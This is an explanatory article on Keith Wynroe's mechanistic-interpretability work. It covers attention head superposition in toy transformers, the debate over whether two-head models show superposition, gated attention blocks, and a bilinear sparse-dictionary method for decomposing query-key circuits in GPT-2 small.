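# Keith Wynroe's work on attention superposition and the dictionary-learning methods around it

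## How attention heads work and what superposition would mean for them

A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models, processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer contains a set of attention heads. A head selects earlier tokens and copies information from them to the current token. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which computations a trained network performs, and heads seem like natural units to study because each has its own weights. But the heads in a layer run in parallel and the network adds their outputs together, so when several heads do a job together, it can be hard to tell what each one does.

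Keith Wynroe has co-written two technical posts on this problem, both of which grew out of ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, a research training programme. In *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* (2023), Lauren Greenspan and Wynroe trained a very small model in which two heads share one task. A year later, Wynroe and Lee Sharkey published a method for finding which properties of two tokens make a head attend from one to the other. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) lists that method among earlier attempts to decompose the same part of attention.

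### The arithmetic of one head

At every token position $i$ the network holds a vector $x_i$, the residual stream. Each layer reads from this vector and adds its results back to it. A head has four weight matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$, and the first three turn the residual stream into a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

These vectors are short. Their length $d_{\text{head}}$ is often 64 or 128, while the residual stream of a large model has thousands of dimensions. The head scores each available source token $j$ against the destination token $i$, and a softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. Those weights are the attention pattern:

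$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

The head then averages the values with these weights and maps the result back to the residual stream. The layer's output is the sum over its heads:

$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad \text{attn}(x)_i = \sum_{n} h^{(n)}(x)_i$$

Textbooks usually stack the heads' results and multiply the stack by one large matrix. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that splitting this matrix into one block per head gives exactly the sum above. So the heads of a layer are independent and additive. This makes analysis easier, but it also causes the difficulty, because later layers receive only the total, and many different sets of contributions add up to the same total.

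The same paper regroups the four matrices into two products, $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$ and $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, so that

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}, \qquad h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

The QK circuit fixes where the head attends. The OV circuit fixes what the head writes once it attends there.

For example, suppose the text is the three tokens "keep it in", every word in the vocabulary has its own dimension of the residual stream, and $d_{\text{head}} = 1$, so that queries, keys and values are single numbers. If the query of "in" is 3 and the keys of the three tokens are 1, 0 and 0, the scores from "in" are 3, 0 and 0. Since $e^3 \approx 20.1$, the softmax gives "keep" a weight of $20.1/22.1 \approx 0.91$ and each of the others about 0.045. If the values of the three tokens are 2, 1 and 0, their weighted average is $0.91 \times 2 + 0.045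 \times 1 + 0 \approx 1.86$. If $W_O$ sends this number to the dimension for "mind", the head raises the score of "mind" as the next word by 1.86.

Each circuit can be changed without changing the other. With a query of 0, the three weights become equal and the output falls to 1, although the OV circuit is unchanged. With the original query but a value of −2 for "keep", the attention pattern stays the same and the output becomes −1.77. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues use the same separation on real models. They run the model once to record the attention patterns, then hold those patterns fixed, which makes a layer's output linear in its input.

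The split is visible in large models too. A 2026 article on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes interpretability research, analyzes an induction head, which looks for an earlier match to the current text and copies what followed it. This head works on poetry and accepts loose matches. The loose matching happened entirely in the QK circuit, and the head copied text as literally as any other induction head.

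The head in the example implements a skip trigram, a rule of the form "if A came earlier and the current token is B, predict C", such as keep … in → mind. Splitting the head into two circuits limits these rules. The QK circuit depends on A and B, but the OV circuit depends only on A, so no part of the head can match C to B. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues point out that a head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must therefore also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". They often found such errors in one-layer models. A second head can correct them, which is one reason to expect computations to be spread across heads.

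### Polysemantic heads, distributed computation and superposition

Researchers often use the name "attention head superposition" for three different ideas. These need to be separated because researchers regularly offer evidence for one as evidence for another.

A *polysemantic head* performs several unrelated tasks. For example, one head might implement both "keep … in → mind" and "Israel … K → nes" (the Knesset is Israel's parliament). These rules share no tokens, and a head with two dimensions can give each rule its own dimension, so neither interferes with the other. A head with 64 dimensions has room for many such rules before any must overlap, so a long list of unrelated tasks is weak evidence that a head's rules overlap.

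A list of the prompts a head responds to can make one task look like several. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) found heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku that respond when a statement is correct. The same heads were active when the model judged whether a banana is yellow and whether 18 + 5 = 23. From the prompts alone, these might look like two tasks. Kamath and colleagues interpret the heads as checking whether properties of two tokens agree, which is one task described more generally.

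A *distributed computation* is one task that several heads carry out together. Suppose "bay" has a score of 1.5 and two heads each add 1 to the score of "mind". It takes both heads to put "mind" ahead. Heads can share a task like this even if ten others in the layer are idle. Training may have settled on two modest contributions instead of one large one, or the task may require moving more dimensions of information than one head can hold.

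Kamath and colleagues also report a real case of this. Given a text about visiting Aunt Sally that breaks off at a second "Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". To suppress the name by changing where heads attend, they had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of the model's heads. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, fewer than half as many were enough. They suspect that heads in later layers normally compensate when earlier ones stop attending. This is good evidence that many heads contribute to one behaviour, but it suggests spare capacity at least as much as a shortage.

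In the strict sense, *superposition* means that a network stores more features than it has dimensions, where a feature is a direction in the model's activations that stands for one property of the input. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a small network to pass five features through two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was rarely active, the network stored more than two, along directions that were not all at right angles.

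A network can represent three features in two dimensions by placing their directions 120 degrees apart, so that each has a dot product of −0.5 with the other two. If only the first is active, with strength 1, reading along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, turns these into 1, 0 and 0. If the first two are active together, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so interference between them makes both features come out at half strength. A network can tolerate this when features are sparse, because they are then rarely active together.

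The analogous claim for heads is that a layer performs more attention tasks than it has heads, by spreading the tasks over overlapping sets of heads and accepting some interference. For example, two heads could implement three skip trigrams: keep … in → mind, keep … at → bay, and keep … to → yourself. When head 1 attends to "keep", it adds 2, −2 and 1 to the scores of "mind", "bay" and "yourself", respectively. When head 2 attends to "keep", it adds −2, 2 and 1. A head that does not attend to "keep" attends to a token with a value of zero, so it adds nothing.

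| Current token | Heads attending to "keep" | mind | bay | yourself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| in | 1 | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| at | 2 | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| to | 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The right word scores highest in each row. One head could not do this, because it would rank the three words the same way whatever the current token. Three heads could do it with one rule each and no unwanted scores. Two heads can also do it, but they add an unwanted 1 to "yourself" after "in" and "at".

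A claim of superposition requires evidence that a layer performs more tasks than it has heads, that the tasks overlap in the heads they use, and that this overlap causes interference. Polysemantic heads, which each perform several tasks, and computations distributed across several heads are not enough, because a layer can have both and still have no more tasks than it can perform without interference.

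It is hard to count the operations a layer performs, and even the count in the table above is open to dispute. Someone could describe the same arithmetic as two operations, one that pushes "mind" against "bay" (the difference between the heads) and one that promotes "yourself" (their sum). There would then be two operations for two heads, and no shortage of heads. In a toy model, the experimenter can choose the number of tasks. Adam Jermyn, Chris Olah and Tom Conerly did this in an update on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where they trained a model with fewer heads than the "attentional features" it had to imitate. Nobody has a comparable list of tasks for a language model.

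Lee and colleagues found the same ambiguity inside a single head. They trained one head to pick the right item out of sixteen by matching two hidden properties, each with several independent coordinates. When the head had at least as many dimensions as there were coordinates in total, it treated every coordinate separately, so the two features the experimenters had defined behaved like many. With too few dimensions, coordinates of the two properties began to interact. This superposition occurs within the query-key space of one head, so it is not evidence that tasks overlap across heads.

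Mathwin, Akar and Sharkey use the term more loosely in *Gated Attention Blocks*, which studies a kind of "attention head superposition" that consists of constructive and destructive interference between the outputs of different heads. By the definitions here, such interference shows that a computation is distributed across heads, but whether it is also in superposition depends on the count.

### Sparse dictionaries

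If features do overlap, looking at individual dimensions or heads will not separate them. Sparse dictionary learning is the standard attempt to do so. It assumes that an activation vector $x$ is a sum of a few entries from a long list, and it learns the list from data. An encoder computes how active each entry is, and a decoder adds the entries back up:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

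Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one dictionary entry, and there are usually far more entries than $x$ has dimensions. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second adds up the activations and so pushes most of them to zero.

The three directions in the plane, $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$, show why the second term is needed. Because they sum to zero, an activation equal to $d_1$ also equals $2d_1 + d_2 + d_3$, and both versions reconstruct it perfectly. The penalty is $\lambda$ for the short version and $4\lambda$ for the long one, so training pushes toward the short one. Researchers report sparsity as L0, the average number of entries active at once. A larger $\lambda$ lowers L0 but worsens the reconstruction, so comparing two dictionaries requires both L0 and reconstruction error.

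A network of this kind that rebuilds its own input is a sparse autoencoder (SAE). A transcoder has the same architecture but is trained to predict a component's output from that component's input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) were the first to develop the idea, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, and they credit two earlier papers that had proposed it without exploring it. They applied it to the MLP, the part of a transformer layer that processes each token on its own, so their reconstruction term was $\lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \rVert_2^2$, where TC is the transcoder.

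The change of target matters because an SAE describes the activations at one point in the network, while a transcoder approximates a step of computation. The influence of one transcoder feature on a later one at the same token is the earlier feature's activation, which depends on the text, multiplied by a dot product of weights that is the same for every text. Transcoder features were also about as interpretable as SAE features in a blind comparison on a model with 410 million parameters, where Dunefsky and colleagues judged 41 of 50 transcoder features interpretable, against 38 of 50 for an SAE.

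The experimenter chooses the number of entries in either kind of dictionary before training, so a dictionary's size can't establish whether there is superposition. A dictionary with 100,000 features, for example, doesn't show that the layer performs 100,000 tasks.

Dunefsky and colleagues traced features through attention heads as well, but they took the attention scores as given and followed only the OV circuit. An attention layer has more internal stages than an MLP, and a dictionary fitted at one stage is silent about others:

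- *Queries and keys.* Dictionaries here address where a head attends. Two separate lists of features are not enough, because a score depends on pairs: some query feature has to meet some key feature. Wynroe and Sharkey's method learns which pairs matter. Kamath and colleagues start from SAEs on the residual stream and expand each score into a sum over pairs of features.
- *Values.* These hold what a head could copy from a source token, before the attention pattern has selected anything. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, trained SAEs on the values of many heads joined into one vector.
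- *Head outputs.* Kissane et al. (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted dictionaries to what arrives at the destination token. The features describe what the heads wrote. They do not explain why the heads attended where they did, and the share that each head contributes to a feature varies from prompt to prompt.
- *The whole layer.* A transcoder for attention predicts the layer's output from its input. It has to take in the full context, since what arrives at one token came from others, whereas an SAE on outputs can train on one position at a time. Jermyn and colleagues' version borrows the original heads' attention patterns and learns, for each feature, which combination of heads carries it. It therefore bears directly on whether features spread over several heads, while the origin of the patterns stays outside it.

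## Toy models in which heads share a computation

Even in toy models, where researchers write the list of tasks themselves, the count proved slippery.

### One source token, several answers

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, a bulletin of informal results, Adam Jermyn, Chris Olah and Tom Henighan trained one-layer transformers on random tokens in which certain skip trigrams appeared more often than chance. They focused on rules that share a source token, such as 0 … 1 → 4 and 0 … 2 → 5. They called such rules, including the earlier ones about "keep", *OV-incoherent* because the OV circuit uses only the source token, which does not determine the output by itself.

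When the data contained more of these rules than the model had heads, each rule was spread over at least two heads. Jermyn, Olah and Henighan interpreted this as superposition and warned that studying a head alone can be misleading. They did not yet know what algorithm the heads implemented.

Two months later, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023*, Tom Conerly, Jermyn and Olah worked out an algorithm for a simpler model with two heads. Head 0 always attends from the current token to itself and raises the score of whatever completes that token's rule. Head 1 attends to 0 if there is one in the text, and then writes nothing. If there is no 0, head 1 attends to the current token and writes the exact negative of head 0's output. With a current token of 1, and outputs of size one, the score of "4" comes out as follows:

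| Text | Head 0 | Head 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 … 1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| 1, with no earlier 0 | +1 | −1 | 0 |

Adding another rule takes only one more entry in head 0 and the matching negative entry in head 1. Two heads built this way can therefore handle many rules without error, if they have enough dimensions to distinguish the current tokens. They would also handle the three "keep" rules without the unwanted score for "yourself" that the earlier two-head solution produced.

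So the thing to count was the algorithm's operations, not the skip trigrams. There are two operations, looking up a completion and cancelling it when the condition fails, and two heads to perform them. Anthropic's researchers wrote that they no longer felt certain "attention head superposition" was the best description. They also noted that models trained on the task divide the work less neatly, with each head handling a subset of the skip trigrams. The algorithm shows that two heads are enough, but it idealises what training produces.

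### Greenspan and Wynroe's two-head model

In the Anthropic task, the source token stays the same and the destination varies. In Greenspan and Wynroe's task, which they called *OV-coherent*, the destination token is always 0 and the right answer depends on two source tokens together. They argued that this task would also push a model to spread its computation over heads, because what a head should copy from one token depends on another token that it is not attending to.

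The inputs are sequences of integers from 0 to 11. In a signal sequence, the last token is 0 and exactly two earlier tokens, called signal tokens, are from 1 to 4. The signal tokens may be equal and their order does not matter, so there are ten possible pairs, each with its own arbitrary completion. The numbers from 5 to 11 are noise. The main model has one layer, two heads with $d_{\text{head}} = 5$, and no MLP, and it solves the task perfectly.

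Its heads mostly attend to one signal token at a time. Head 0 attends to 2 if there is a 2, otherwise to 3, otherwise to 4, and to 1 only if there is nothing else. Head 1 uses the reverse order: 1, 4, 3, 2. This makes each head's choice informative about the rest of the text. If head 0 attends to 3, there can't be a 2 anywhere, so the OV circuit can leave out the completion for (2,3). Idealised a little, the heads raise the scores of these completions:

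| Token attended to | Head 0 writes for | Head 1 writes for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1,1) | (1,1), (1,2), (1,3), (1,4) |
| 2 | (1,2), (2,2), (2,3), (2,4) | (2,2) |
| 3 | (1,3), (3,3), (3,4) | (2,3), (3,3) |
| 4 | (1,4), (4,4) | (2,4), (3,4), (4,4) |

The sequence "3 … 4 0" contains no 2, so head 0 attends to 3 and writes for (1,3), (3,3) and (3,4). It also contains no 1, so head 1 attends to 4 and writes for (2,4), (3,4) and (4,4). Only (3,4) gets a contribution from both heads, so it scores highest.

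The sequence "3 … 3 0" shows why the orders have to be reversed. Head 0 again writes for (1,3), (3,3) and (3,4), but head 1 now attends to 3 as well and writes for (2,3) and (3,3), so (3,3) wins. If both heads used head 0's order, they would both attend to 3 in "3 … 3 0", "3 … 4 0" and "3 … 1 0", and the model's output would be the same in all three cases. The same problem arises for any two signal tokens that both heads rank the same way. Two heads that each attend to a single token can avoid this only if one head's order is the complete reverse of the other's.

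Greenspan and Wynroe suggested that large models might use a blurrier version of this to make sure that some head attends to each important token. They proposed looking for pairs of heads with inverted preferences in language models, but did not search for them in the post. They also did not vary the sparsity or importance of the signal tokens, although in the standard account, sparsity makes superposition worthwhile.

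### The objection

A long comment on the post disputes that the model shows superposition at all. Its writer links to an essay as the writer's own, *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*, which identifies the writer as Lawrence Chan. Chan's main point is that one head can do the job. Let it attend equally to both signal tokens, and let its OV circuit add these amounts to the ten completions:

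| Token | (1,1) | (1,2) | (1,3) | (1,4) | (2,2) | (2,3) | (2,4) | (3,3) | (3,4) | (4,4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

For "3 … 4 0", the rows for 3 and 4 add up to 4 for (3,4) and to at most 3 for anything else. (The head actually averages the two rows, which halves every number but doesn't change the ranking.) For "3 … 3 0", the row for 3 counts twice, so (3,3) gets 6 and the next-highest score is 4. Replacing the 3s in the table with 2s would produce a tie when a token repeats, and replacing them with 4s would make (3,3) tie with (3,4) when the text contains a 3 and a 4.

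If one head is enough, two heads sharing the task cannot be evidence that the model has run out of heads. Chan made the stronger claim that each head represents something like half a feature, not more than one. The task has ten skip trigrams, but Chan's table treats each signal token separately, so here again the number of rules is a poor guide to the number of operations. Chan suggested that the limited rank of each head's OV circuit partly explained the split. That seems doubtful for the main model, because a table with four rows has a rank of at most four and each head had five dimensions. Training may have found a two-head solution first.

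Chan's essay makes the same point about neurons. A small network that learns to multiply $x$ by $y$ can approximate the squares of $x + y$ and $x - y$ and subtract one from the other. Each neuron then responds to both inputs and looks polysemantic, although the problem has only two dimensions and nothing is competing for space.

Wynroe replied that Chan was right about the concept. Wynroe wrote that the post was a first attempt at the subject and had used "superposition" sloppily, because polysemanticity, distribution and interference were not enough to establish it. Wynroe had also found the one-head solution on paper before training anything, and the post mentions that one head can solve the task when $d_{\text{head}}$ is at least 4. But two heads with $d_{\text{head}} = 1$ also solve the task perfectly, and Wynroe thought this model did depend on the ranking of tokens and the interference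 between heads. The post showed the wider model only because its plots were easier to read.

This defence does not fit well with the post's results. Greenspan and Wynroe reported that some models learned a "split attention" scheme instead, in which both heads attend to the same tokens to different degrees, but only when $d_{\text{head}}$ was below 3. They found these small models much harder to interpret. So the clean ranking comes from a model that did not need two heads, and the model that might have needed them is in the range where the ranking did not always appear.

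The task does not force a ranking on two one-dimensional heads either. Let both heads attend equally to the two signal tokens, and let their values be (1, 0) for token 1, (3, 1) for token 2, (2, 2) for token 3 and (1, 5) for token 4. For "3 … 4 0", the heads deliver the average of the values for tokens 3 and 4, which is (1.5, 3.5). The ten possible averages all point in different directions in the plane. Let the output weights for each completion be a unit vector in the direction of its average. The right completion then always scores highest, because a vector's dot product with a unit vector is largest when the two point the same way. Some of the margins are thin, but scaling up the weights widens them. The threshold of 4 is the size at which every signal token can have its own dimension, but it is not a strict limit, since one head with $d_{\text{head}} = 2$ could carry the same two numbers.

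Four tokens in two dimensions do have to overlap, so the narrow model comes closer to superposition in the strict sense. But it lacks dimensions. Greenspan and Wynroe gave this a separate name, "bottleneck superposition", and suspected that both kinds might occur together.

*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) later examined this kind of crowding in the QK circuit of a single head. It describes a toy head with five dimensions that had to match between five and ten pairs of features, some of which mattered more to its attention scores than others. Most of the head's singular vectors, the perpendicular directions along which its QK matrix acts independently, still aligned with one feature each. The surplus features mainly shared the weakest direction, where the head could not distinguish them and sometimes matched a feature with a partner from another pair.

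Wynroe still thought two things in the post were worth keeping, neither of which depends on superposition. One is the inverted rankings, and the other is the idea that a head can convey information about a whole text by attending to one token in it.

### Setting the number of tasks in advance

The earlier example of a model with fewer heads than "attentional features" comes from Anthropic's January 2024 *Circuits Updates*. Jermyn, Olah and Conerly generated five features, each with its own OV matrix and a random attention pattern for every sample, and gave the model only two heads to imitate their combined output.

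The model learns just ten numbers, which say how much of each feature goes into each head. Write $m_f$ for the two numbers that belong to feature $f$, $A^{(f)}$ for its attention pattern and $W^{(f)}$ for its OV matrix. The model uses the same numbers to mix the patterns and the OV matrices, so the two heads together produce

$$\sum_{f,\,g} (m_f \cdot m_g)\; W^{(g)} \sum_j A^{(f)}_{ij}\, x_j$$

The model needs only the terms with $f = g$. The others are interference, because they take tokens that feature $f$ attends to and pass them through the OV matrix of feature $g$. As in *Toy Models of Superposition*, some interference is unavoidable, because the five vectors $m_f$ cannot all be at right angles in two dimensions. Jermyn, Olah and Conerly reported that the learned vectors formed a geometry very similar to the one in that paper. A ReLU after the heads can again remove some of the interference.

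The signs of superposition mostly disappeared when the OV matrices were dense rather than sparse, probably because every interfering term then disturbs every dimension of the output.

Five features share two heads in this model and interfere with each other, so it meets the strict definition. However, the model is given the five attention patterns and only has to add them up, using weights that can be negative. A real head has to compute its pattern from queries and keys, and a softmax never gives a negative weight. The model therefore shows that superposition across heads would be a good way to compress attention if heads could form the right mixtures of patterns. Anthropic's team made the problem a priority partly because of this result, and Jermyn and colleagues later reported significant evidence of attention superposition in a language model.

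*In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (He, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studies a one-layer transformer with ordinary heads, each with its own queries and keys. The researchers gave the model a list of inputs with their outputs and trained it to predict the output for a new input. With a single regression task and two heads, one head took a positive sign and the other a negative one. Together they approximated a step of gradient descent, with lower error than a single head could reach. The model had more heads than tasks, so a shortage of heads can't explain why they shared the computation.

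He and colleagues then gave the model several regression tasks at once. The heads specialised when they outnumbered the tasks, but individual heads encoded several tasks when there were more tasks than heads, though fewer than twice as many. This comparison, which Greenspan and Wynroe's experiment lacked, is much better evidence of a real shortage of heads than a single trained model can be, although the model still has only one layer and does linear regression.

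The same difficulty appears in a slightly larger model. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer with eight heads per layer to label images of handwritten characters from 12,800 classes. Each prompt showed two labelled images and then a third to label. By the end of training, heads in the second layer attended from the third image to its correct label in the prompt and copied that label to the output. These heads behaved similarly on average but differed on individual prompts, and none put all its attention on the correct label.

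Singh and colleagues suspect that the model stores its 12,800 skip trigrams in superposition across the heads, but they call their evidence preliminary. All of these rules use the same OV operation, copying the label, so any overlap could lie mostly within each head's QK circuit, which matches images to labels. The eight heads could then make slightly different errors that average out.

### Gated attention blocks

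Mathwin, Akar and Sharkey went back to Anthropic's skip trigrams with a practical aim. If a layer has spread its rules over several heads, they wanted to train a replacement layer in which each rule has a head of its own. The replacement in *Gated Attention Blocks* has twice as many heads as the original, and each head has a gate for every pair of tokens. The head computes a query gate $a_i$ from the destination token and a key gate $b_j$ from the source token, multiplies them, and clamps the result between 0 and 1:

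$$G_{ij} = \min\big(1,\ \max(0,\ a_i \cdot b_j)\big)$$

It then multiplies its ordinary attention pattern by this mask, so a gate of 0 stops the head from reading that source token. In these experiments $a_i$ and $b_j$ were single numbers, which was enough for simple rules about tokens.

Training minimises the squared difference between the outputs of the old and new layers, plus a penalty on the gates. For each pair of tokens the penalty is an "L0.6 norm" across heads:

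$$\Big(\sum_h \big(G^{(h)}_{ij}\big)^{0.6}\Big)^{1/0.6}$$

The penalty is 1 for one fully open gate, about 1.59 for two half-open gates, and about 3.17 for two fully open gates. An ordinary sum would give the same penalty for one fully open gate as for two half-open ones, so the exponent pushes the layer to use a single head per pair. Mathwin, Akar and Sharkey also normalised the value and output weights. Without this, the layer could have shrunk all its gates and compensated with larger weights.

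Their main test was a model with four heads and five rules, from 0 … 1 → 6 to 0 … 5 → 10. They counted a rule as belonging to a head if the model still ranked the right answer first after they switched off any combination of the other heads. In the original layer, four rules each belonged to one head and the last was spread over all four heads. In the replacement layer, which had eight heads, every rule belonged to a single head. They got the same result for models with two heads and three rules, models with three heads and four rules, and models whose weights they had set by hand to share rules between heads.

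It is hard to say how much of this is due to the gates, because Mathwin, Akar and Sharkey did not thoroughly compare the new layer with an ordinary layer of eight heads, or with a gated layer trained without the penalty. Eight heads are enough to give each of the five rules its own, so the extra heads alone might have separated some of the rules. Several heads in the new layer also seemed to do nothing, and nobody checked whether they helped to match the original output.

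A deeper problem with the test is that the new layer could reproduce the original layer's outputs by a different method. The new layer assigns one head to each rule on the experimenters' list, but Anthropic's July algorithm shows that the list need not match the original layer's operations. Mathwin, Akar and Sharkey did not work out how their trained models solved the task, and they noticed that the heads did not always attend fully to the shared source token, although the intended mechanism requires it. Starting the new layer from noisy copies of the original weights might have kept the two layers closer together, but in their trials, starting from random weights separated the rules more reliably.

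Mathwin, Akar and Sharkey also warned that their penalty might not address the sharing that Greenspan and Wynroe described. It compares heads only where they read the same source token from the same destination. In "3 … 4 0", head 0 reads from 3 and head 1 reads from 4. With one open gate on each source-destination pair, the total penalty is 2 whether both gates belong to one head or to two, so it does not encourage the layer to combine the work in one head.

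The trained model is not a perfect example of this, because its heads change roles. In "2 … 3 0", for example, head 1 reads from 3. A gate in such a model depends only on the two tokens it connects, so both heads would need an open gate for 3 in every text, and the penalty would apply after all. The penalty would, however, miss a pair of heads that always read different tokens. *Gated Attention Blocks* includes no experiment on either case.

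A reader's comment on the post describes another arrangement that the penalty cannot undo. Suppose three jobs each involve copying more information from one token than a single head can carry, so each needs two heads. Three heads can cover all three jobs by overlapping: heads 1 and 2 do the first, 2 and 3 the second, and 3 and 1 the third. Six heads could do the same work with a separate pair for each job. Each job opens two gates on its token in both arrangements, so the penalty is the same.

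## Wynroe's decomposition of where heads attend

Greenspan and Wynroe could work out how their toy heads ranked tokens because the only inputs were integers from 0 to 11. In a language model, a head might attend to a token because the token is a name or ends a clause, and the attention pattern looks the same either way. Wynroe and Sharkey's *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, published in July 2024, presents a method for finding the reason.

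One problem Wynroe saw with training ordinary sparse autoencoders on queries and keys is that an attention score depends on pairs of features, one from the query and one from the key. Separate dictionaries cannot show which features pair up.

The other problem is that much of the variation in queries and keys disappears in the softmax. If a head gives three tokens scores of 8, 1 and −3, the first gets more than 99.9% of the attention. Swapping the other two scores changes each by 4 but moves less than 0.1% of the attention. If two tokens have scores of 8 and 7, swapping them changes each by only 1 but moves 46% of the attention. An autoencoder that minimises squared error on queries and keys needs dictionary entries for both kinds of variation, although only the second has much effect on what the model does.

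### Rebuilding the pattern

Wynroe and Sharkey trained two transcoders side by side, one for queries and one for keys. Each takes in the residual stream, after the model rescales it for attention, and outputs the queries or keys of every head in the layer. They studied GPT-2 small, which has 12 heads per layer and 64 numbers in each head's query or key. Each feature therefore has one direction in the residual stream that activates it and, for each head, a separate 64-number vector that it adds to that head's query or key.

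Training computes an attention pattern from the transcoders' reconstructed queries and keys and minimises its KL divergence from the original pattern, so the reconstructions do not have to match the original queries and keys. KL divergence is zero when two probability distributions match and grows as they differ. An L0.5 penalty on the features' activations keeps them sparse, much as the L0.6 norm does for the gates in gated attention blocks.

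Rebuilt queries and keys can match the original pattern and still differ from the originals, because rotating all of them in the same way leaves every score unchanged. So Wynroe and Sharkey added two auxiliary losses. One compares the original pattern with the pattern from rebuilt keys and original queries, and the other uses rebuilt queries and original keys. Rotated keys would do badly on the first, because the original queries do not rotate with them. Wynroe later told a reader that training still converged without these losses, but took longer and ended slightly worse.

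### The table of feature pairs

This first step still leaves two separate lists of features. To find the pairs that matter, Wynroe and Sharkey built a table with one entry for every query feature $a$, key feature $b$ and head $h$. The entry is the dot product of the vectors that the two features add to that head's query and key:

$$M^{(h)}_{ab} = d^{(h)}_{Q,a} \cdot d^{(h)}_{K,b}$$

It gives the amount that the pair adds to the head's score when both features have an activation of 1. Suppose a layer has two heads and each dictionary has two features:

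| Query feature | Key feature | Head 1 | Head 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| name expected next | character's name | 3 | 2 |
| name expected next | Python variable | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Python code | character's name | 4 | 0.1 |
| Python code | Python variable | 0.2 | 0 |

A large entry can matter less than a small one, because an entry's effect also depends on whether its two features are active together and how strongly. The 4 has no effect if stories and code never appear in the same text, because its two features are then never active together. Wynroe and Sharkey suspected that models might pack such features close together to save space, which would produce large entries that never matter. The 0.2 adds 5 × 0.2 × 4 = 4 to head 1's score if the two Python features typically have activations of 5 and 4, while the pair in the first row adds only 3 if its features typically have activations of 1.

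The second step therefore trains a mask $m$, with one value for each entry in the table. The mask starts at 1 everywhere, and the score becomes

$$\hat{s}^{(h)}_{ij} = \sum_{a,b} f_a(x_i)\; m^{(h)}_{ab}\, M^{(h)}_{ab}\; g_b(x_j)$$

where $f_a$ and $g_b$ are the activations of the query and key features. Training again minimises the KL divergence from the original pattern, with an L0.5 penalty on the mask, so entries that do not help to reproduce the pattern shrink to zero.

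In the example, a good mask would keep the 3, the 2 and the 0.2. If the heads can attend to only two tokens in a story, a name and a token with no active features, head 1's scores are 3 and 0, so it puts 95% of its attention on the name. Head 2's scores are 2 and 0, so it puts 88% there. The masked table shows that both heads use the name pair and only head 1 uses the Python pair.

The full formula has one more term, for the query transcoder's bias, a constant vector added to every query. The term is needed because this bias interacts with key features, so it can make a head prefer some source tokens whatever the destination token is. A constant in the keys needs no such term, because it adds the same amount to every source token's score and the softmax cancels it.

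### Results on GPT-2 small

Wynroe and Sharkey applied the method to layers 2, 6 and 10 of GPT-2 small, counting from 0. Each dictionary had 2,400 features, of which a token activated 14 to 20 on average. The full table had 2,400 × 2,400 × 12 entries, or about 69 million, and the mask kept between 25,000 and 51,000 of them.

With the rebuilt patterns, the model recovered almost all of the performance it lost when they set the patterns to zero. This is a lenient comparison because, as they noted, removing the patterns does not hurt the model very much compared with removing other components.

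The reduction from 69 million entries is also less impressive than it looks. Between 80% and 95% of the features died during training, which means that they stopped activating at all. These are the numbers that survived:

| Still active | Layer 2 | Layer 6 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query features | 144 | 157 | 270 |
| Key features | 524 | 256 | 466 |

Multiplying these counts by 12 heads gives between 0.5 and 1.5 million entries in which both features are alive. About 98–99% of the full table therefore involves a dead feature, and the mask can remove those entries without losing anything. Wynroe and Sharkey say the mask removes 80–90% of the entries between live features. The counts in the table imply at least 89%, since even 51,000 remaining entries would be less than 11% of the smallest layer's live entries. This is a large reduction, but it leaves tens of thousands of entries to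 interpret in each layer.

The number of live features stayed about the same when Wynroe and Sharkey changed the dictionary size or the learning rate. They took this as partial evidence that a layer's attention depends on few of the features in the residual stream. They also thought their training was probably poor, and they had not tried resampling, a standard way to revive dead features.

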